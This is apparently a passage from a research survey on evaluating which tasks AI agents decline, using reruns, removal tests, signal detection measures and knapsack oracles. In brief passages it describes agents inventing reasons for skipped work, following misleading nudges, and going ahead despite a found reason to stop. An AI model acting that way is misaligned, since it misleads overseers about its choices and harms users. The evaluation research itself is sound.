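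Removing the menu lowered every model's agreement with the reference labels, by 14 to 40 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 95.0% to 56.9%, and gpt-oss-20B from 68.6% to 53.8%. The eight models' scores ranged from 69% to 95% with the menu but only from 54% to 62% without it, so the menu accounted for most of the apparent differences between them as well as for the high scores.

The size of the drop is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the records and the reference labels, and no human checked them. Some of the drop may also come from matching errors, where a model describes a failure correctly but the software assigns its answer to the wrong label. Mazaheri and Mazaheri estimate that this happened to about 3 to 5% of the free-text answers, but they did not verify the estimate.

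In a separate test, models chose what an agent should do next: act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover from an error. Removing the menu lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.9 points for the commercial models and 6.2 for the open ones. However, the models still had to pick one of six types of action, such as a tool call or a question to the user, which correspond closely to the six labels on the menu. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that menus matter less for decisions than for diagnoses.

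None of the six labels covers leaving a worthwhile task because another is a better use of time. An agent that declined report 7 for that reason would have to label it "stop" or "refuse", and the evaluator couldn't tell it apart from other cases with the same label. Even a better set of labels would suggest reasons the agent had not considered. Evaluators could ask an open question first and show the labels only afterwards, in a separate copy of the conversation.

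Evaluators could also ask about an item that doesn't exist. If the backlog has twelve reports, they might ask why the agent left report 13 alone. An agent that replies that report 13 affected too few users is inventing reasons, and its explanation for report 7 deserves less trust. This check is untested, and it would catch only careless invention, because an agent can easily look up whether a report exists.

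### Turning choices into something to score

Two research projects offer ways to score the choices themselves. In *Decision-Centric Research*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) break scientific work into 24 types of decision, each with its own kind of answer. In one type, the model picks the next action from four candidates, and in another it decides whether to continue, modify, branch or abandon a line of research. Before answering, the model sees a summary of the project's question, methods, experiments and evidence. To compare actions, the framework takes the expected progress from each and subtracts a penalty for the tokens, computing, time and human attention it would use.

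Their benchmark covers ten of the 24 types with 2,000 cases. A small model they trained on such cases gave the expected answer 89.4% of the time. A version that saw only the question, without most of the project summary, scored 27.8%. The much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which saw the summary but was not trained on the cases, scored 36.4%. The small model also gives a probability for every option. After calibration, Zeng and colleagues could reduce each menu to a shortlist averaging 1.5 options, which included the expected answer 97.1% of the time. An evaluator could treat the remaining options as the ones the model had ruled out, without asking it for a reason.

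The problem is that the expected answers come from rules the researchers programmed. When they asked a separate model to judge 60 cases from an earlier version with three decision types, it agreed with the rules in 15 (25%), while random guessing would have matched 23%. The high score therefore shows that a small model can learn the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules capture good research judgment. A backlog with planted options avoids part of this problem, because the evaluator can measure how long a fix takes and how many users it helps.

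In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) instead count the alternatives a model rules out in its written reasoning. They trained small models to find the best explanation for a set of facts, as a doctor does with symptoms, and used another model to check the reasoning for what they call differential elimination. An alternative counts only if the text gives a reason grounded in the evidence for ruling it out, such as a symptom that contradicts a diagnosis. Listing an option, dismissing it without a reason or stating a vague preference does not count.

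In the one model whose reasoning was analysed, the average number of eliminations per answer rose from 0.79 before training to 0.97 after training that rewarded only correct answers. It rose to 1.29 when training also rewarded accounting for the facts and reasoning from facts to explanation. The training never rewarded eliminations directly, and the additional rewards also improved accuracy, so the extra eliminations are less likely to be empty padding. However, expressions of uncertainty also rose, from 0.87 to 1.37 per answer. Both measures are total counts per answer, so some of the increase in eliminations could come from the model writing more.

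An elimination would also need to be defined differently for a backlog. A doctor rules out a diagnosis because it is wrong, but an agent may decline an accurate report of a bug that is worth fixing. Declining a report should therefore count as an elimination only if the agent names a better use of the time.

If agents were rewarded for the number of options they declined, they would probably pad the list. Salimi and colleagues left backtracking and expressions of uncertainty out of their training reward because a model could raise both by staging false corrections or hedging more. Similarly, an agent could divide report 7 into "fix it now", "fix half of it" and "rewrite the invoice page", and reject all three with sensible reasons. It would help to limit the list to the three best options that the agent left undone and check whether the most valuable planted report is among them. Each weak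 entry would then take the place of a better one.

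## Can declined options be inferred from choices alone?

Economists often study what people want by changing the options on offer and watching what they choose. Evaluators can do the same with an agent, without asking it for reasons. Unlike economists, they can also save the agent's situation just before a choice and return to it as often as they like.

| Test | What the evaluator does | What the test cannot distinguish | Use so far |
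|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | Restarts the agent many times from one saved state and counts how often it takes each option | An option the agent rarely notices from one it notices and usually declines | Researchers have rerun agents from saved states, but to measure success or to train them |
| Removal | Takes away the chosen option and sees what replaces it | A runner-up from an option the agent considers only once its favourite is gone | Run on agents for training; a related test removes search results |
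| Improvement | Makes a declined option better in steps until the agent takes it | A more acceptable option from a more noticeable one | A proposal; shopping experiments come close |
| Irrelevant change | Alters an option the agent should ignore and checks whether its choice changes | An agent that rightly rejected the option from one that never saw it | Run on single decisions by a language model; shopping agents have faced related changes |

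### Rerunning the same moment

An agent may choose differently each time it restarts from the same point because of random sampling. Suppose an evaluator restarts the backlog run 100 times from the point just after the page of reports loads. The agent begins with report 3 in 70 runs, report 5 in 25 and report 7 in 5.

The agent's 5% rate of taking report 7 may mean either that it usually declines the report or that it usually overlooks it. If the agent took the report whenever it noticed it, then it never declined the report in those 100 runs. Even if the agent never takes report 7 in 20 reruns, the true rate could be as high as 14% (at the usual 95% confidence level). With 100 reruns, that limit falls to 3%.

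The saved state must include the files, databases and clock as well as the conversation. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates warning systems for robots, requires a restored state to reproduce the original run. It reruns each saved point four times at first, and increases this to 16 where the result is close to the dividing line. The same approach would save money in a backlog test, since close choices need more reruns than lopsided ones.

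*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) forces agents to take alternative actions instead of waiting for them to choose those actions. The researchers saved 1,036 decision points from the runs of tool-using agents and copied each one once for every kind of action the agent was allowed to take. In each copy, they forced the agent to take the assigned kind of action on its next turn, then let it finish freely and recorded its success, its costs and any critical error. This estimates what each alternative would have led to, but not how close the agent came to choosing it.

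### Removing the favourite

If the agent picks report 3 in every rerun, the evaluator learns nothing about how it ranks the other reports. This may happen often. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, which documents a software package for analysing choices, describes a test in which GPT-4o mini chose from each menu of actions 20 times. Only 8 to 12% of menus produced mixed answers.

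If the agent takes report 5 once report 3 is removed, report 5 may have been its second choice all along. Or the agent may have stopped reading at report 3 the first time, and read on only because report 3 was missing. An agent that works down the list will always replace a missing report with the next one, so the evaluator should also shuffle the page.

The closest thing to this test on agents is a training method. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restored a coding agent's saved state at up to four points in a run, ruled out the action the agent had taken, and sampled a replacement from the agent's own probabilities. The agent then continued to the end. If the original run fixed the bug and the alternative didn't, training credited the original action. With equal training time, a 14-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified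 with this method, compared with 36.7% with ordinary training on outcomes.

An evaluator would need to include decisions the agent is nearly certain about, which the method skips, because removing an option would add the most information where rerunning the agent reveals the least. The method also removes only a single tool call. An agent that can't open report 3 with one command may open it with another, so the evaluator would have to remove the report itself.

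*Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents that a search agent has received, replays the run from that step, and repeats this for every document and every search. It attributes any later difference to the missing document. This is justified only if an unaltered replay would repeat the original run. Otherwise, the evaluator also needs unaltered replays to measure how much the agent varies by chance.

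### Revealed attention

Removing an option that the agent did not choose can reveal whether the agent considered it. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, worked out when this inference is valid. They assume that a chooser has a stable ranking and picks the best option it considers, though it may not consider every available option. They also assume that removing an option the chooser did not consider does not change which others it considers.

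Suppose an agent that can fix only one bug sees reports 3, 5 and 7, and fixes 3. When the evaluator removes report 5, the agent fixes 7 instead. If the agent had never considered report 5, removing it would have left the same options under consideration, and the agent would have fixed 3 again. It must therefore have considered report 5, and since it chose 3 anyway, it must have preferred 3 to 5. The evaluator can thus identify report 5 as a declined option without reading the agent's reasoning.

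The same choices don't show whether the agent declined report 7 or didn't notice it. The agent may like report 7 best but overlook it whenever report 5 is on the page, in which case it didn't notice report 7 in the original choice. Or it may like report 3 best, report 5 next and report 7 least, but overlook report 3 when only 3 and 7 are there. In that case, it weighed report 7 in the original choice and declined it.

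PrefGraph's experiment contains a real case of this kind. GPT-4o mini was given a job applicant with five years of Python experience but no computer science degree. It chose "phone screen" when the only other option was "hold", but switched to "hold" when automatic rejection was added to the menu. By Masatlioglu and colleagues' reasoning, the model considered rejecting the applicant and preferred to hold. PrefGraph counted 37 such reversals across 250 combinations of case and prompt, with random sampling switched off, and attributes them to the model drifting towards the middle of any menu. If so, the model has no stable ranking and the theory's assumptions fail, although the extra option clearly affected the choice.

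The method's main weakness is that it needs inconsistent choices, so it can reveal less about agents with better judgment. An agent that compares all twelve reports and picks the best will pick the same one if a worse report is removed. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that perfectly consistent choices could come from an agent that considers every option or from one that notices only the option it picks.

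The assumption that removing an unconsidered option doesn't affect what the agent notices is also doubtful for a language model. Deleting a report shortens the page and moves the other reports up, which could change what the agent notices. Evaluators could reduce this problem by replacing the report with a notice of the same length that offers no work.

### Finding the acceptance threshold

The improvement test estimates how good a declined option must become before the agent takes it. Suppose an evaluator varies the value of report 7, keeps the time to fix it the same, and reruns the choice many times at each value. The agent takes the report in 5% of runs when it is worth 4 points, 50% when it is worth 6, and 90% when it is worth 8. The acceptance threshold is near 6 points, where the agent is equally likely to take or decline the report.

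The evaluator can compare this threshold with the opportunity cost. If the agent could earn 5 points from other work in the same time, it should accept anything above 5. A threshold of 6 suggests it is a little too selective, or that it expects about one fix in six to fail. The gradual rise in acceptance from 5% to 90% suggests its estimates or its threshold vary between runs, because an agent with exact estimates and a fixed threshold would switch abruptly from never accepting to always accepting.

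An agent with no threshold at all could produce the same three numbers if it took every report it noticed, and noticed report 7 more often when the bug sounded more serious. Hiding the value behind a tool call helps, because the evaluator can then count only the runs in which the agent opened the details. (Whether to open them is a separate decision, which depends on the report's reservation value.)

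*What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) shows how to separate attention from preference using choices alone. In one of its models, consumers stay with their present product unless it becomes bad enough to make them look at the alternatives. For consumers who always compare everything, raising the price of the present product by $100 has the same effect on choices as cutting every rival's price by $100. Consumers who aren't looking at the alternatives will miss the rivals' price cuts but may notice the increase, so the difference between the two effects reveals how attention changes.

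For an agent, the present product could be the task it is already working on. Suppose it checks its backlog in 20% of runs and switches tasks in half of those, or 10% overall. The evaluator tries two changes:

| Change | Runs in which the agent checks the backlog | Switches if it checks | Switches overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Current task worth 20 points less | 60% | 70% | 42% |
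| Every alternative worth 20 points more | 20% | 70% | 14% |

Both changes alter the comparison by 20 points, so an agent that checks is equally likely to switch after either one. The evaluator sees only the last column, but 42 divided by 14 is 3, so the agent must have checked three times as often when its current task got worse. To turn this ratio into checking rates, the evaluator also needs a case in which the agent is certain to check, such as a current task that has become worthless.

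In a laboratory test, people chose from known subsets of ten goods. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl used only those choices to recover accurately how often each good had been available. The method does not seem to have been tried on agents. Such a test would need tasks that take equal time, because the same change in value affects the profitability of short and long tasks differently. It would also need to hide the alternatives' values until the agent checks them, because better alternatives might otherwise attract its attention.

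Telling a chooser the value of an attribute can change how much that attribute affects the choice. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, told participants the value of a desirable attribute and found that they paid much more attention to the attribute, even when they already knew its value. If an evaluator improves report 7 by adding a line about the number of affected users, the agent may therefore respond to the added line as well as to the number. Every version should include the same line, with only the number changed.

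### Shopping agents

The largest experiments of this kind on agents concern shopping. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, software that alters web pages before an agent sees them. An agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to add the better one to its basket. The researchers combined 50 pairs of products with ten persuasive messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", and attached each message to one product, the other or neither. They ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models.

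In the original pairs, a higher customer rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 34 to 81 percentage points for 14 of the models. Thirty people who made 50 choices each showed a difference of only 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

The effect of price depended heavily on whether the ratings differed:

| Model | Effect of being cheaper, original pairs | Effect of being cheaper, equal ratings |
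|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.5 points | 75.5 points |
| o3 | 15.2 points | 83.3 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.2 points | 93.2 points |

The researchers suggest that many agents look first at ratings and use price mainly to break ties. This complicates the improvement test. If an evaluator lowers the price of a poorly rated product and the agent's choices barely change, the evaluator might conclude that the agent had not considered the product, even though the agent had compared the options and rejected it for its rating. Evaluators should therefore improve a declined option in more than one respect.

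The size of the price difference also mattered surprisingly little. The agent was more likely to choose a product that was clearly cheaper, but further price cuts increased that likelihood only modestly. The point at which the agent switches therefore shows where one price drops below the other, not how much the agent values a saving.

Adding a persuasive message is close to an irrelevant change, but some messages contain useful information, such as a "buy one, get one free" offer or a ban on returns. Tab order is a cleaner test. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the product it viewed first by 89 points in the original pairs, which is hard to explain by any comparison of the products' merits. Most other models showed no clear order effect in those pairs. More did when ratings and prices were equal, but using order to break a tie may be harmless.

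The agents had instructions to visit both tabs and record what they found, so they had almost certainly seen the product they did not choose. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how agents choose between options they have inspected, but provide little evidence of which options they would have inspected on their own.

### Suggestions and defaults

Cherep and colleagues also tested whether agents follow suggestions in the basket game described earlier, where players pay to reveal prizes. In some games, the software offered one basket as the default. People ended up with that basket in 51% of games without the offer and 88% with it. For GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini, the estimated rate with the offer was 100%.

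Accepting the default was reasonable on average, because it was the basket with the most prizes and accepting it saved the cost of looking. The models earned 176 to 180 points when offered the default, and people earned 175. Suggestions at the start of a game did more harm, as they usually pointed to a randomly chosen basket. People took the suggested basket 37% of the time and earned 172 points, while the models took it 62 to 99% of the time and earned 137 to 159.

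Other games suggested a new basket after the player had chosen one. The models sometimes switched even when the new basket was worse. An evaluator could easily mistake such a switch for evidence that the agent had compared the two baskets and declined the first. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* similarly notes that a compliant agent's scores can look human when it happens to receive good suggestions.

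Cherep's *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (2026), the published version of the study, reports that newer reasoning models can resist nudges as well as people do, but only in some configurations and with a lot of computation.

### Changing the model's confidence

Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity can alter the model while keeping the options the same. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used this approach to find out why models decline to answer questions. They first gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, and estimated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to those answers. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer.

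GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, mostly those it had been less confident about. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its earlier confidence was about 77%. This is an acceptance threshold inferred from choices, like the 6 points for report 7. The prompt probably raised the threshold by warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, an open model, to test whether confidence causes the decision. They compared its internal activity on questions where it was more and less confident, then added or subtracted the difference while it considered new questions. Gemma declined 28.2% of questions without interference, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. They estimated that 67% of the effect came from changes in confidence and 26% from changes in how the model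 used its confidence to decide.

The intervention clearly changed the decision, but the evidence that it did so through confidence is weaker. The researchers defined confidence partly by how strongly the model leaned towards declining, so the activity they added may have contained a tendency to decline as well as uncertainty. The 67% figure has the same problem, because their measure of confidence included the probability of the "decline" option.

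In a further experiment, researchers told GPT-4o to decline whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. It followed the instruction only loosely. With a stated threshold of 46%, it declined about half the time when its confidence was 80%. An evaluator who tells an agent to ignore bugs worth less than 6 points should therefore measure the threshold the agent actually uses.

These were multiple-choice questions, and the models declined because they might be wrong, not because they had something better to do. A similar test of priorities would change an agent's internal estimate of report 7's value and check whether the agent then works on the report. This is still a proposal, and it requires first finding such an estimate inside the model.

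## How should decisions not to pursue something be scored?

The simplest score is the share of decisions the agent got right, but this works badly when most options are not worth pursuing. Suppose an agent faces 100 options, of which 20 are worthwhile, and it pursues 16 of the worthwhile ones and 24 of the others.

| | Pursued | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthwhile | 16 (hits) | 4 (misses) | 20 |
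| Not worthwhile | 24 (false alarms) | 56 (correct rejections) | 80 |

The agent was right about 16 + 56 = 72 options, so it scores 72%. An agent that pursued nothing would score 80%.

Scoring each row separately removes this anomaly. The first agent decided correctly on 80% of the worthwhile options and 70% of the others, while the idle agent decided correctly on 0% and 100%. If the evaluator reports the lower of each agent's two figures, the first agent scores 70% and the idle one 0%. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this kind because a script that always paid for expensive help succeeded on 76.3% of tasks overall, but on only 12.2% of those that called for saving.

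### Judgment and willingness

An agent may pursue the wrong options because it can't tell good ones from bad ones, or because it is too willing to pursue anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates these two causes. It assumes that the agent judges how promising each option is and pursues those it rates above some cut-off. These judgments are noisy, so the agent rates some poor options above some good ones.

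Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression of a worthwhile option and the average impression of any other, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between those averages. Both come from the hit rate H (the share of worthwhile options pursued) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of the others pursued). The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve:

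d′ = z(H) − z(F) = z(0.8) − z(0.3) = 0.842 + 0.524 ≈ 1.37

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ (0.842 − 0.524) ≈ −0.16

An agent with a d′ of 0 can't tell the options apart at all. A negative c means that it leans towards pursuing options, and a positive c that it leans towards declining them. A second agent with almost the same d′ can have a very different score:

| | Worthwhile options pursued | Others pursued | Decisions right | d′ | c |
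|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 72% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Second agent | 10 of 20 | 7 of 80 | 83% | 1.36 | 0.68 |

The second agent gains 11 points by being more reluctant, not by having better judgment. Whether its reluctance is wise depends on what each mistake costs. Under the theory's assumptions, the best criterion is

c = ln(k × r) / d′

where k is the number of poor options for every worthwhile one (here 4), and r is the loss from pursuing a poor option divided by the loss from missing a worthwhile one. If both mistakes cost the same, the first agent's best criterion is ln(4)/1.37 = 1.01, so it is far too willing. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the best criterion is 0. The first agent's actual criterion would be ideal if a miss cost about five times as much.

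Real models also differ in both sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). Liu and colleagues calculated the two measures for the 17 models in AgentAbstain, the benchmark of paired tasks that tests refusing and asking. They treated abstaining as the response to detect, so a positive c means that a model leans towards acting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar sensitivity (1.78 and 1.73), but GPT-5.5 leaned more towards acting (c was 0.47, against 0.01 for Opus). DeepSeek V4 Pro was more inclined to act than V3.2 (c rose from 0.49 to 0.76) but not clearly better at telling when it should (d′ went from 1.27 to 1.32).

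The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters when trying to improve an agent. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) made models more willing to act by altering their internal activity, then trained some models to behave that way without the alteration. The training shifted the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too willing.

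*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that d′ is independent of the agent's willingness to pursue options only if its impressions of good options and of bad ones both follow normal curves with the same spread. An evaluator can't check this from yes-or-no decisions but can from ratings, so they could ask a copy of the agent to rate each option on a scale.

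The criterion also depends on the prompt. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were AI-written. Raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. An agent's criterion in a backlog test may therefore reflect a prompt phrase such as "work efficiently" as much as any lasting tendency.

Rates of exactly 0 or 1 cause a different problem, because z is then infinite. A common correction, which *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies to refusals, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. But this gives the idle agent rates of 0.5/21 and 0.5/81, and so a d′ of 0.52, although it has shown no judgment. The error comes from the groups' unequal sizes and disappears if the test contains equal numbers of worthwhile and other options.

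### Six tasks under one budget

The four-outcome table counts missing a catastrophic bug and missing one that is only slightly useful to find as the same mistake. Using the table also requires the evaluator to know which options are worthwhile. To account for each option's value and the resources it requires, the evaluator can compare the agent with an oracle, an ideal chooser that knows how every option would turn out.

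Choosing the best set of tasks under a fixed budget is a knapsack problem, named after the problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. For each task, let v be its value, h the hours it takes, and y equal 1 if the agent would succeed and 0 if it would fail. The oracle sets x to 1 for the tasks it pursues and 0 for the rest, so as to

maximise Σ v·y·x, subject to Σ h·x ≤ B

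where B is the budget. Suppose an agent has six hours and six tasks. The database migration would be worth 30 points, but this agent always fails at it.

| Task | Hours | Points earned | Points per hour | Best total with it | Best total without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash on start-up | 4 | 20 | 5.0 | 26 | 27 | −1 |
| Broken export | 3 | 14 | 4.7 | 27 | 26 | +1 |
| Wrong totals | 3 | 13 | 4.3 | 27 | 26 | +1 |
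| Slow search | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 26 | 27 | −1 |
| Misaligned icon | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 22 | 27 | −5 |
| Database migration | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 27 | −25 |

The oracle fixes the export and the totals, which fill the six hours exactly and earn 27 points. It declines the crash, even though it has the highest profitability, because fixing it would leave two hours, enough only for the slow search or the icon. The diet model's ranking by profitability can fail here because tasks are indivisible and the time is fixed.

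Regret is the oracle's total minus the agent's. A regret of 5 is serious when the oracle earns 10 and minor when it earns 500, so evaluators often divide regret by the oracle's total. But even a random choice may earn much of that total when time is plentiful. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, a test in which models plan which problems to attempt under a token budget, therefore also use a scale with random choice at 0 and the oracle at 1:

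score = (agent − random) / (oracle − random)

The random chooser takes tasks in random order and stops at the first one that doesn't fit in the remaining budget. It earns an average of 15.05 points across all 720 orders of the six tasks.

| What the agent does | Points | Regret | Share of oracle's total missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export and totals (the oracle's choice) | 27 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
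| Crash and search (highest profitability first) | 26 | 1 | 4% | 0.92 |
| Icon, search and export (shortest first) | 22 | 5 | 19% | 0.58 |
| Random order, on average | 15.05 | 11.95 | 44% | 0 |
| Migration, then icon | 2 | 25 | 93% | −1.09 |
| Nothing | 0 | 27 | 100% | −1.26 |

Scores can fall well below 0. When random choice does nearly as well as the oracle, a small mistake can produce a very low score. If the budget covers every task, random choice and the oracle do equally well and the score is undefined. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta rely on regret in that case.

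### "Worthwhile" depends on the set and the agent

In the last column of the six-task table, an option is worthwhile if the best point total with it is higher than the best point total without it. Whether a task is worthwhile therefore depends on the time available and on what has already been done. With seven hours, the best choice is the crash and the export, for 34 points, so the extra hour makes the crash worthwhile and the totals no longer worthwhile. If someone else fixes the totals first, the crash and the search are worthwhile and the export is not.

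The agent's own abilities matter just as much. An agent that could complete the migration would earn 32 points from the migration and the icon, so it should do those two tasks and skip the other four. An evaluator who used the same answer key for this agent and one that couldn't complete the migration would penalise at least one of them for a correct decision. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta avoid this by having each model attempt every problem first, then building an oracle for each model from its own successes and token use.

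A single attempt per problem is an unreliable basis for an oracle. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta repeated the attempts, all three had the same outcome in only 83% of cases. Suppose the agent would complete the migration one time in five. Attempting it then has an expected value of 6 points for five hours of work, so declining it is clearly right. But if the one recorded attempt succeeds, the oracle earns 32 points, and an agent that sensibly fixed the export and the totals instead has a regret of 5.

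A fairer reference would use each task's chance of success and average duration, but not the outcome of a particular attempt. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) gives a model a similar task, dividing one token budget among several problems using only its predictions of each problem's token use and reward.

The differences in the six-task table also provide a graded scale. Dong and colleagues point out that a criterion based on yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples. If an evaluator replaces obvious duplicates with bugs that are almost worth fixing, an agent with the same cut-off will look both less discerning and more willing. Their test avoids this by calculating how much each action, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room, would help, and then finding the point on that scale at which a model's answer is yes half the time. The improvement test finds an acceptance threshold in much the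 same way.

In that test, none of the models whose criterion the researchers could measure well answered yes reliably more often to the most helpful actions than to slightly helpful ones. A model that only distinguishes helpful actions from unhelpful ones could pass a test that presents one option at a time, but it would have no good basis for choosing between two useful tasks when there is time for only one.

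### Declined options produce no results

An oracle requires knowing how every task would have turned out, but a declined task never produces a result. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) illustrates it with small loans. The lender learns whether an applicant repays only if the loan officer approves the application, so the data can't show whether the extra loans made by a more generous system would have been repaid.

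The agent with 100 options pursued 40, and the results show that 16 of those were worthwhile. Without results for the other 60, the evaluator knows only that between 0 and 60 of them were worthwhile, so the agent's hit rate could be anywhere from 21% (16/76) to 100%. Planted options only partly solve this problem, because they may differ from the ordinary options that make up most of a backlog.

An evaluator can use saved copies of the environment to estimate how many declined options were worthwhile. The evaluator picks some declined options at random, restores a copy for each, and has the agent carry out the option. The evaluator then weights each result by the inverse of the sampling rate. If 15 of the 60 declined options are run, each result counts for four options, so one worthwhile option among the 15 implies about four among the 60. If the agent pursued 16 other worthwhile options,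 its estimated hit rate is 16/20 = 80%.

Small samples give unreliable estimates. If four of the 60 declined options are worthwhile, a random sample of 15 will contain none of them 31% of the time, and the evaluator will conclude that the agent missed nothing. Concentrating the runs on options that the agent came close to choosing in reruns would be better. If there are 20 of these, the evaluator could run ten of them, each weighted by 2, and five of the remaining 40, each weighted by 8. If two of the ten and none of the five prove worthwhile, the estimate is 2 × 2 + 0 × 8 = 4 missed options, from the same total of 15 runs.

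The evaluator has to fix the sampling rates before seeing any results and give every declined option some chance of being selected. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on similar conditions to get exact estimates from ordinary records. It has to assume those conditions hold, whereas an evaluator who draws the sample can guarantee them.

An evaluator can use a forced run in two ways. If the agent works only on report 7 and then stops, the run shows how long the fix takes and whether it succeeds, which the knapsack calculation requires. If the agent fixes report 7 and then continues to the deadline, the evaluator can compare the final total with that of a run in which the agent skipped the report. This comparison includes the effect of the work that report 7 displaced, but also random variation in everything the agent did afterward. *RippleCP*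 (2026), which compares matched pairs of runs by coding agents, found that the difference within a single pair can change sign, and it repeats unstable cases.

The copies must also behave like the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) recommends measuring this by running the same fixed actions in a restored copy and in a reference environment, then reporting how often the results agree. Outside services are harder to copy. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving agents' environments, keeps each copy's local files and programs separate, but it can do the same for a remote service only if the service supports independent branches. If report 7 requires a message to a real customer, the evaluator has to simulate the customer.

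Saving a copy takes little time compared with using it. *RippleCP* reports averages of 4.4 seconds to save a state and 9.7 seconds to restore one, but the work that follows may take hours. When Li and colleagues trained a coding agent by replaying alternatives to its actions, total computing time rose from 188 to 321 processor-hours for the same number of original runs.

Even with a perfect copy, an agent forced to fix report 7 may work differently from one that chose to. D'Amour notes that the statistical methods for loans assume the outcome depends only on the decision, not on who made it or how. An evaluator could test this assumption by also forcing the agent to carry out some options it chose freely, then comparing the success rates.

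### Scoring stated chances of success

Forced runs also let evaluators check the estimates in an agent's decision records. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. If an agent gives the fix for report 7 a 60% chance of working, it scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the fix works and 0.6² = 0.36 if it fails.

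An agent can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. If the true chance of success is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the agent's error, which is zero only when the agent states the true chance. The second is luck in the outcome, which no forecaster can remove. An agent may therefore have a worse Brier score only because its tasks are closer to even odds. If the evaluator can repeat each fix many times, the first term is a better measure. For example, if the agent gives the fix for report 7 a 0.6 chance of working and it works in seven of ten runs, the estimated error is (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01.

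Scoring only the pursued options would distort the results, since the agent probably pursued some because it overrated its chances and declined others because it underrated them. The sampling weights correct for this. Suppose the average Brier score is 0.18 for the 40 pursued options and 0.30 for a random sample of 15 of the 60 declined ones. The estimate for all 100 is (40 × 0.18 + 60 × 0.30)/100 = 0.25. Averaging the 55 results without weights would give 0.21 and make the agent look better than it is.

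### A scorecard with four parts

The following scorecard is a proposal that combines these measures. Each part can go wrong while the others are sound.

| Part | What the evaluator measures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Share of planted options that the agent opened or named | The log, and questions put to copies of the conversation |
| Valuing | Errors in estimated value and time; Brier score for chances of success | Decision records, compared with results for pursued options and a sample of declined ones |
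| Choosing | d′, criterion and regret, for the options that the agent noticed | Choices, compared with those of the oracle |
| Reporting | Share of stated reasons that correctly predict a new choice | Reruns in which the evaluator changes one figure |

An agent's regret can be divided among the first three parts. Suppose the agent with six hours never notices the wrong totals. The most it can earn from the other five tasks is 26 points, by fixing the crash and the search, so the oversight adds 1 point of regret. It then values the crash at 10 points instead of 20, so the export, the search and the icon look like the best set. That set earns 22 points, so the misjudgment adds another 4. Finally, it fixes the export and the search but stops with an hour left, although it knows about the icon. It ends with 20 points, so stopping early adds 2. The total regret is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7.

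Another agent might notice all six tasks, value them correctly, and still fix only the export and the search. It would also get 20 points, a regret of 7, and a score of 0.41 on the random-to-oracle scale. The first agent mainly needs better estimates of what a bug is worth, while the second needs to act on the estimates it already has.

In AgentAbstain tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, Gemini 3.1 Pro never found that reason in 13.7% of runs, and found it but went ahead anyway in 22.1%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 0% and 29.2%. Making the reason easier to find might help Gemini, but it would do little for GPT-5.2, which always found it.

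Reporting doesn't affect regret, because an agent can choose perfectly and still give false reasons. If an evaluator averaged the reporting score with the other parts, an agent could make worse choices and keep the same overall score by explaining them better.

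## How well do agents choose what to leave alone?

An agent can leave the wrong task alone because it misjudges its chance of success, because it misjudges how long the task would take, or because it estimates both correctly and still chooses badly. The six-task example, in which an agent has six hours, gives a case of each:

| Failure | Example | How an evaluator could isolate it |
|---|---|---|
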